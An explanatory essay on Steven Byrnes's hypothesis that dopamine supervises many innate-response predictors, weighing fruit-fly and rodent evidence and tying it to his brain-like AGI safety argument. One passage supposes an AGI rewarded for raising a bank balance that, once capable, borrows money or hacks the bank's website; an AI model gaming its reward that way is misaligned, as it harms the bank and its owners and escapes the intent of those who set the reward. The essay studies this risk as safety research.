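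The July 2024 revision also limits the proposal to part of the extended striatum. Byrnes thinks most of the extended striatum estimates how good or bad things are, as the critic does in the standard account. Only a smaller portion, in parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the shell of the nucleus accumbens, would hold the "dozens-to-hundreds" of predictors for bodily reactions such as freezing or releasing the stress hormone cortisol. He disagrees with the standard view mostly about this smaller portion.

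Byrnes predicts that the central amygdala contains dozens of small groups of neurons, each with a genetically fixed target in the hypothalamus or brainstem. Each group would also receive its own dopamine signal, often from that same target. For example, one group might always correspond to goosebumps, while each animal would learn what should trigger them. A commenter on the June 2021 post doubted that a brain could match up such distant connections so precisely. Byrnes replied that it already has to do this elsewhere, such as when connecting the motor cortex to the nerves that control the hand rather than the foot.

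Byrnes has some evidence for the separate outputs. Lischinsky and colleagues (2023) studied two groups of amygdala neurons with different embryonic origins and found that they respond in very different circumstances and connect to different cells. Heimer and colleagues (2008) described the outputs from the accumbens shell and neighbouring areas as loose bundles of fibres with countless contact points along their length. Byrnes interprets these as the outputs of hundreds of cell groups, each connecting to its own target. But diffuse signals that reach many targets at once could look just as messy, and neither finding concerns the returning dopamine signals.

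### Dopamine that rises when things go badly

On the dopamine itself, Byrnes cites two papers, including Lammel and colleagues (2014), which discusses "non-conventional" dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, one of the midbrain's main sources of dopamine. These neurons appear to connect to roughly the areas where he puts the bodily predictors, and they reportedly fire in different patterns from other dopamine neurons. Byrnes finds this intriguing but says he has no more specific explanation.

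The work of Verharen and colleagues (2020) is more useful to Byrnes. They discussed dopamine neurons that fire in bursts when something bad happens, the opposite of what a reward prediction error should do. By his count, four of the five regions these neurons reach are associated with bodily predictors. If a mouse freezes in terror, the predictor for freezing should learn to respond more strongly next time, so a burst there makes sense even though the event was bad.

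This is evidence against a single reward signal sent everywhere, but not yet for many separate teaching signals. A frightened mouse freezes and also releases cortisol, so on Byrnes's account the teaching signals for both reactions should occur together. One general alarm signal sent to all four regions would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing separate signals from a general alarm would require events that call for one reaction without the other. For instance, salt on the tongue should correct a salivation predictor but not a freezing predictor.

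Byrnes explains the fifth region, the tail of the striatum, differently. In June 2021 he suggested that a dopamine burst there rewards the visual system for drawing attention to a threat, such as a lion hidden in the grass. Seeing the lion is bad news for the animal, but the circuit detected it correctly. The burst would be a separate dopamine signal, but still a reward.

### One reward signal or many teachers

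Byrnes once cited a third piece of evidence, a 2019 study in which Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in mice running through a virtual maze. Different neurons responded to different things, including the mouse's position, its speed and the visual cues it passed. Byrnes removed most of his discussion of varied dopamine signals after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw convinced him that these results were unrelated to bodily predictors and had another explanation.

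Daw and Engelhard are both authors of a paper that offers such an explanation. Lee, Sagiv and colleagues (2024), in *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity*, propose that each dopamine neuron computes a reward prediction error for only some features of the situation. In a simple version, neuron i computes

δᵢ(t) = r(t)/N + γVᵢ(t+1) − Vᵢ(t)

Here N is the number of neurons and Vᵢ is the part of the expected reward that comes from neuron i's features. The δᵢ sum to the ordinary reward prediction error.

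Suppose there are two neurons, one for sounds and one for position, and γ is 1. A tone that raises the expected reward by 0.8 produces a response of 0.8 in the sound neuron and 0 in the position neuron. Unexpected juice worth 1 produces 0.5 in both. The neurons therefore respond differently to cues but alike to the reward. Byrnes's teaching signals should also differ when the outcome arrives, because juice should trigger salivation but not freezing. Differences in how dopamine neurons respond to cues are therefore weak evidence for his account, and the Engelhard recordings fit a single reward signal with different inputs to each neuron at least as well.

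The 2025 work by Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues gives stronger support to the idea of separate teaching signals. They trained mice to move one way or the other depending on a sound, and found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum signaled an action prediction error, the difference between the movement the mouse made and the movement it was expected to make. This signal strengthened links between sounds and movements whether or not the movement was rewarded. It was not enough for learning the task without the reward signal, but it helped stabilize the learned responses.

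This is close to supervised learning, with the movement just made as the right answer. Byrnes's supervisory signal differs because it can mark a response as correct even when the animal didn't make it. A mouse that failed to flinch should learn to flinch, whereas an action prediction error would teach it to stay still again. The result shows that mammals have at least two kinds of dopamine teaching signal, which makes a third more plausible, but it does not test the bodily predictors.

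### Dopamine and learning about the senses

The rat experiments with valueless cues by Costa, Shimbo and colleagues again raise the question of whether dopamine helps animals learn to predict what they will see or hear. A commenter had asked Byrnes about this under the 2021 version of his post, citing a 2017 study by Melissa Sharpe and colleagues.

That study used a version of blocking without reward in the early stages. Rats first learned that cue A leads to cue X. They then encountered A together with a new cue, C, again followed by X. Since A already predicted X, the rats would normally learn little about C. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons at this stage, the rats did learn that C leads to X, as later tests showed once X had been paired with food. In a related test, suppressing dopamine weakened the link between two cues.

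Byrnes replied that sensory areas can learn from their own prediction errors without dopamine. He suggested that dopamine controls when decision-making areas learn. For example, if someone jumps for a tree branch and it breaks, that sequence of actions isn't worth storing. He objected to calling the rats' learning dopamine-supervised because of the number of dopamine neurons it would require, at least one separate neuron for each dimension of the output.

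The commenter accepted that but had meant something simpler, that dopamine might enable learning without specifying what to learn. One signal could do this for any number of predictions. This would also explain why suppressing dopamine prevented learning even though the rats' sensory predictions were presumably still wrong. If so, dopamine could cause learning unrelated to reward without being a supervisor in the sense Byrnes's hypothesis requires.

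Byrnes questioned whether the predictions had been wrong. If he is idly watching traffic and a green car follows a red one, he wasn't expecting any particular colour, so there is no error to correct. He thought that some area beyond the primary visual cortex controls whether the brain makes a strong prediction, but he was unsure which one.

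## What the fly circuit does in Byrnes's account of brain-like AGI

Byrnes's work on dopamine is part of a larger project. In his series "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", published in 2022 and last revised as a whole in January 2026, he asks what a brain-like AGI would want and how its builders could influence that. His answer depends on dividing the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem, and he uses the fruit fly as a small example of both.

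Byrnes estimates that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. He compares the Steering Subsystem to "business logic", the many specific rules in a company's software, such as which tax form goes with which state. An animal's rules might include getting goosebumps when cold. The Steering Subsystem carries out some of these rules by itself, and its rewards would explain why a squirrel and a human learn such different things with a similar cortex. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes imagines a squirrel's brainstem rewarding it for burying nuts and a human's brainstem rewarding high social status, though he says this is oversimplified.

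Recent maps of the mouse brain fit this division. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) point out that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain far more types of neuron than the cortex or cerebellum, despite having fewer neurons. They argue that a learning circuit can grow by copying the same few parts, whereas each innate rule needs its own. They count the mushroom body as a learning subsystem. Its many Kenyon cells do come in only a few types, but its few output neurons come in many, so the pattern doesn't hold throughout the fly circuit. Having few cell types also doesn't prove that a region starts out useless. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing, so their interpretation isn't independent support for his.

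### Learning from scratch

A circuit learns from scratch, in Byrnes's sense, if it initially sends useful signals no more often than chance. Examples include a blank flash drive and a neural network with random weights. Genes can still determine how the circuit learns, how its parts connect and how fast each part changes.

Byrnes connects the fly to this argument through pattern separation. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he reasons that if each Kenyon cell mixes a few randomly chosen inputs, the genome can't specify what any particular cell will respond to, so an output neuron would have to learn what the cells' activity means.

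The wiring looks largely random. In 2013, Caron and colleagues labelled individual Kenyon cells and traced their inputs. *Shedding Light on Inter-Individual Variability of Olfactory Circuits in Drosophila* recounts that most cells combined inputs at random, and that neither odour preferences nor developmental origins explained the combinations. Byrnes adds that even genetically identical flies have different wiring. *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies* (Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues, 2020) reports that flies can learn arbitrary input patterns as cues, which makes sense if the patterns mean nothing to the fly beforehand.

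Byrnes also argues that the human genome, at under a gigabyte, is too small to specify the wiring of the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells. At about four inputs per cell, even one bit per input would take 25 gigabytes. This argument doesn't work for the fly, because choosing 7 inputs from about 50 types for each of 2,000 Kenyon cells would take only about 10 kilobytes to specify. Yet the fly's wiring is still largely random, which suggests that randomness is useful in itself or easier to grow.

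The wiring isn't completely random, however. According to *Drosophila olfaction*, a later map by Zheng and colleagues (2022) showed that inputs carrying food-related odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance. Byrnes allows for this structure, since he claims only that the wiring is random at a small scale. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* gives an example in visual Kenyon cells, which sample their inputs at random but from a limited pool. Only 469 of the 7,851 visual projection neurons reach them, directly or indirectly.

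A bigger problem for Byrnes is that random wiring can still produce predictable outputs. In *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared the same output neuron in six locusts and found that its responses to six odours had an average correlation of 0.66 between animals. In simulated pairs of fly brains with different random wiring and no learning, the responses of matching Kenyon cells had an average correlation of 0.06, but those of the output neurons had a correlation of 0.98. Adding learning made the outputs less alike. Similarly, in real flies, responses are more uniform in mutants that learn poorly.

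The reason is that the random wiring averages out over many cells. Suppose each of 1,000 Kenyon cells takes input from 7 of 50 odour channels at random and fires when at least 6 of its 7 are active. An odour that activates 25 channels will make 49 cells fire, give or take 7, and one that activates 30 will make 139 fire, give or take 11. Which cells fire will differ from fly to fly, but an output neuron that adds them up will respond more to the second odour in practically every fly. An innate response could evolve that relies on this difference. Mittal and colleagues note that some output neurons take part in innate behaviours.

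The novelty detector in compartment α′3 may be an example, since it only has to learn when to stop responding. So Byrnes goes too far when he says that nothing can use the signals from a random layer without learning. But an output neuron probably does need learning to pick out a particular odour. In the example above, two odours that each activated 25 channels would produce about the same total, and only changes at individual synapses could separate them.

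Byrnes's broader claim about the human brain doesn't depend much on the fly. He says most of his confidence in it comes from how well it has helped him explain other facts about brains and behaviour. But his only experimental evidence that pattern separation is random comes from the fly, and he says he isn't sure whether this holds in vertebrates.

### Two routes for smells

Evolution can't connect an innate reflex to neurons in a learning circuit if it's unpredictable what each neuron will come to represent. Byrnes's example is a mouse that runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to represent such shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do so. The reflex therefore needs a separate visual system with innate wiring, which the brainstem provides. Byrnes says he would give an AGI two sensory systems as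 well, though some writers see the brain's duplicated senses as clumsy design.

Flies have the same arrangement for smell. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* notes that researchers think the lateral horn, the other destination for odour signals, underlies innate behaviour. *Experience-dependent plasticity in the olfactory system of Drosophila melanogaster and other insects* describes some projection neurons that bypass the mushroom body. Parnas and colleagues' experiment supports this division of labour, since untrained flies chose normally without their Kenyon cells' output.

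But that experiment tested only a simple choice between two odours. Flies don't have to learn the alerting response to new odours, yet this response needs output neurons in the mushroom body. The anatomical split between learned and innate behaviour is therefore only approximate. Byrnes could accept this, since he expects minor exceptions.

Byrnes also looked for the same split in the roundworm C. elegans. If the fly and human learning circuits have a common origin, the shared ancestor must have had some kind of Learning Subsystem, and a simpler living animal might give a hint of it. In a footnote added in July 2024, he cites Ha and colleagues (2010), who found one smell pathway for learning and another for innate responses. He thinks this broadly fits his picture, but he doesn't know whether the worm's learning pathway learns from scratch. Having two pathways is also consistent with a learning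 circuit that is partly useful from birth.

### How a short-term predictor learns to look further ahead

Predicting a fraction of a second ahead is enough to time a flinch but not to prepare the gut for a meal ten minutes away. Byrnes extends the range by adding a loop between the predictor and the Steering Subsystem.

In his example, the predictor's output is a request for digestive enzymes. The predictor learns to predict its supervisory signal 0.3 seconds ahead, and a switch in the Steering Subsystem sets that signal. Most of the time, the Steering Subsystem defers to the predictor, so the body makes the amount of enzyme requested and the same request goes back to the predictor as its supervisory signal.

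Innate circuits override the predictor's signal in two situations. If the animal is eating and has too little enzyme, they trigger the production of more. If the predictor has been signaling for enzymes for a long time and no food has arrived, they stop production. In both cases, the override signal also serves as the supervisory signal for the predictor.

If y is the predictor's output, R is the value set by an override, and each time step is 0.3 seconds, the error is

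δ(t) = y(t+1) − y(t) when the Steering Subsystem defers

δ(t) = R − y(t) when it overrides

The first line is the temporal difference error with no reward and γ equal to 1. Unlike in the standard version, an override in Byrnes's version replaces the prediction instead of adding to it, so the predictor learns to predict the next override rather than the sum of everything still to come.

Suppose a diner sees a menu, then a plate, and then starts eating, which triggers an override of 1. To keep the example short, treat these as three successive time steps, and let each error change the output by half its size:

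| After meal | Output at the menu | Output at the plate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The first meal changes only the response to the plate. From the second meal on, the response to the plate trains the response to the menu.

Over ten minutes, a correction would have to pass back through 2,000 steps like these, which would take far too many meals. To solve this, Byrnes proposes that some context lines stay active for a long time. The thought "I'm getting lunch" might last from the bus ride to the first bite. If the override strengthens the connection from that thought, the diner will start making enzymes on the bus next time.

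When the context doesn't change, the predictor learns nothing from deferring, because y(t+1) and y(t) are the same. Byrnes illustrates this with a story from the therapist David Burns, who as a schoolboy stood on a tall ladder, terrified, until his fear suddenly disappeared after perhaps 15 minutes. Byrnes thinks that an innate circuit overrode the alarm, and that this correction retrained the predictors that had produced it. This is only one reading of an anecdote, but the model does predict a long period without change, followed by an abrupt change.

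Byrnes calls the learned predictors in these loops Thought Assessors. They include the critic and the many bodily predictors that he places in the striatum.

Byrnes uses the fly mainly as an example of such an array. Adam Marblestone, the friend who sent him the fly research, makes the same comparison in a 2025 essay for Asterisk. He cites the fly's roughly 20 kinds of dopamine neuron as a sign that brains have long been able to train many assessors. He also says the details of the theory are far from validated and that testing it properly would probably take large brain-mapping projects.

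The fly evidence for the loop itself is weaker. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar's simulated networks did need feedback for second-order conditioning, which resembles how the learned response to the plate trains the response to the menu here. But that doesn't show that the fly has a switch between deferring and overriding.

### Why choosing the reward doesn't choose the goal

Thought Assessors would let innate circuits respond to things they can't represent. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The hypothalamus can't represent a scientist, but a Thought Assessor could learn which patterns of activity in the cortex tend to come before an innate reaction, and one of those patterns might represent the scientist. The Steering Subsystem would receive only the predicted reaction, in a form it can use.

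Someone designing a brain-like AGI would face the same difficulty as evolution. The AGI would store its knowledge in huge, unlabeled learned data structures. Concepts like "cure Alzheimer's disease" and "act ethically" would be somewhere in those structures, though early in training they might not exist yet. A programmer therefore couldn't simply write code that rewards the AGI for wanting those things. The code would have to reward something it could detect, and what the AGI came to want would depend on what it learned to associate with that reward.

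A trained fly shows this gap on a small scale. The shock triggers the dopamine, but the fly learns to avoid the odour and will avoid it even when no shock follows. Natural selection favoured having descendants, but the genome couldn't attach a reward to that concept, so people have innate drives for things like food and company instead.

Even a reward that is easy to measure can go wrong. Byrnes imagines programmers rewarding an AGI for increasing a bank balance. This might work well until the AGI became capable enough to borrow money or hack the bank's website. He expects developers to choose rewards like this anyway, because such rewards produce results early on. Sympathy and other social instincts would take much more work to reproduce, and he thinks an AGI could be highly intelligent without them, as some sociopaths are.

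Most of this argument doesn't depend on the fly. Any machine-learning system that starts with random weights learns from scratch, however insect and human brains work. The case for giving innate reactions their own senses also follows from learning from scratch, and the mouse illustrates it as well as the fly does. The fly matters more to Byrnes's proposed solution, which is to find out how the human brain produces kindness and design an AGI's rewards accordingly. That research depends on the brain having an array of Thought Assessors with innate teachers. The fly makes such an array more believable, but it can't show which human circuits produce kindness.

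### Objections and replies

Jeff Hawkins also divides the brain into a learning part and an innate part, but he reaches the opposite conclusion from Byrnes about danger. As Byrnes paraphrases him, the cortex has no goals of its own, so copying it should be safe. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex. He argues that a useful AGI would also need something to steer it, and that the danger depends on how people design that part.

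Unlike evolution, engineers can also examine a trained network, find the neurons that represent a concept and connect a reward to them. Byrnes supports this kind of research but doesn't think it will be enough. Some learned knowledge may be impossible to describe, there would be millions of concepts to check, and the AGI would keep changing as it learned. A company that kept pausing to inspect its AGI might lose out to a less careful competitor. These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't show that the approach can't work.

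Other researchers reject learning from scratch itself. Some compare evolution to pretraining, in which engineers train a network before giving it a new task. On this view, the cortex starts out with useful connections. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker argue for innate modules. A commenter on Byrnes's post accepted his argument for the mushroom body and cerebellum but not for the cortex, noting that animals with no visual experience already have cortical neurons tuned to lines at particular angles.

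Byrnes's post allows for learning before birth, perhaps from waves of spontaneous activity in the retina. That could explain the tuned neurons, but it makes his claim harder to test, because a useful response at birth no longer counts against it. The commenter eventually agreed that a program learning from scratch could end up working much like a brain, which is enough for the safety argument.

Another reader suggested that evolution might preset some of a predictor's connections so that it works a little from birth. Byrnes replied that the fly's atypical output neurons might be an example, since their extra inputs seem to bypass the random mixing. He would bet against anything similar in humans, and he thought it would matter little because the circuit would still need teaching signals and nearly all the information in the adult circuit would still come from learning. This is a good defence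 of the safety argument, but if the atypical neurons do work from birth, part of the mushroom body doesn't learn from scratch by his own definition.

A third objection concerns which circuit should learn from a mistake. Suppose someone laughs on hearing about a tragedy, and other people react badly. A commenter on *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies* pointed out that the laughter was the mistake, but the planning circuit might learn to avoid the topic instead. Byrnes answered that the planning circuit can tolerate some wrong rewards, and he thought direct experience would usually correct them, as when food that seemed appealing turns out to taste disgusting.

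This works better for food than for laughter. Taste buds signal to the brainstem almost immediately that food is bad, but recognising that a laugh was inappropriate depends on learned social knowledge. Separate dopamine signals, like those in the fly's compartments, would help only if the brain could identify which circuit caused the error.

### Brain-like AGI and language models

Byrnes treats brain-like AGI as a different kind of system from today's large language models. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his January 2026 announcement of the revised series, he describes an AGI that keeps learning, plans using its own model of the world and has a place in its code for a reward function. He argues that language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, which helps them follow instructions sensibly. He doesn't expect agents that learn mainly by reinforcement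 to have that benefit.

He also wrote that the language models available in January 2026 were nowhere near able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Models have improved a great deal since then. Marblestone writes that if language models reach general intelligence without becoming more brain-like, Byrnes's model of the brain will have little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes's concern about rewards would still apply to language models to the extent that reinforcement learning shapes what they pursue.
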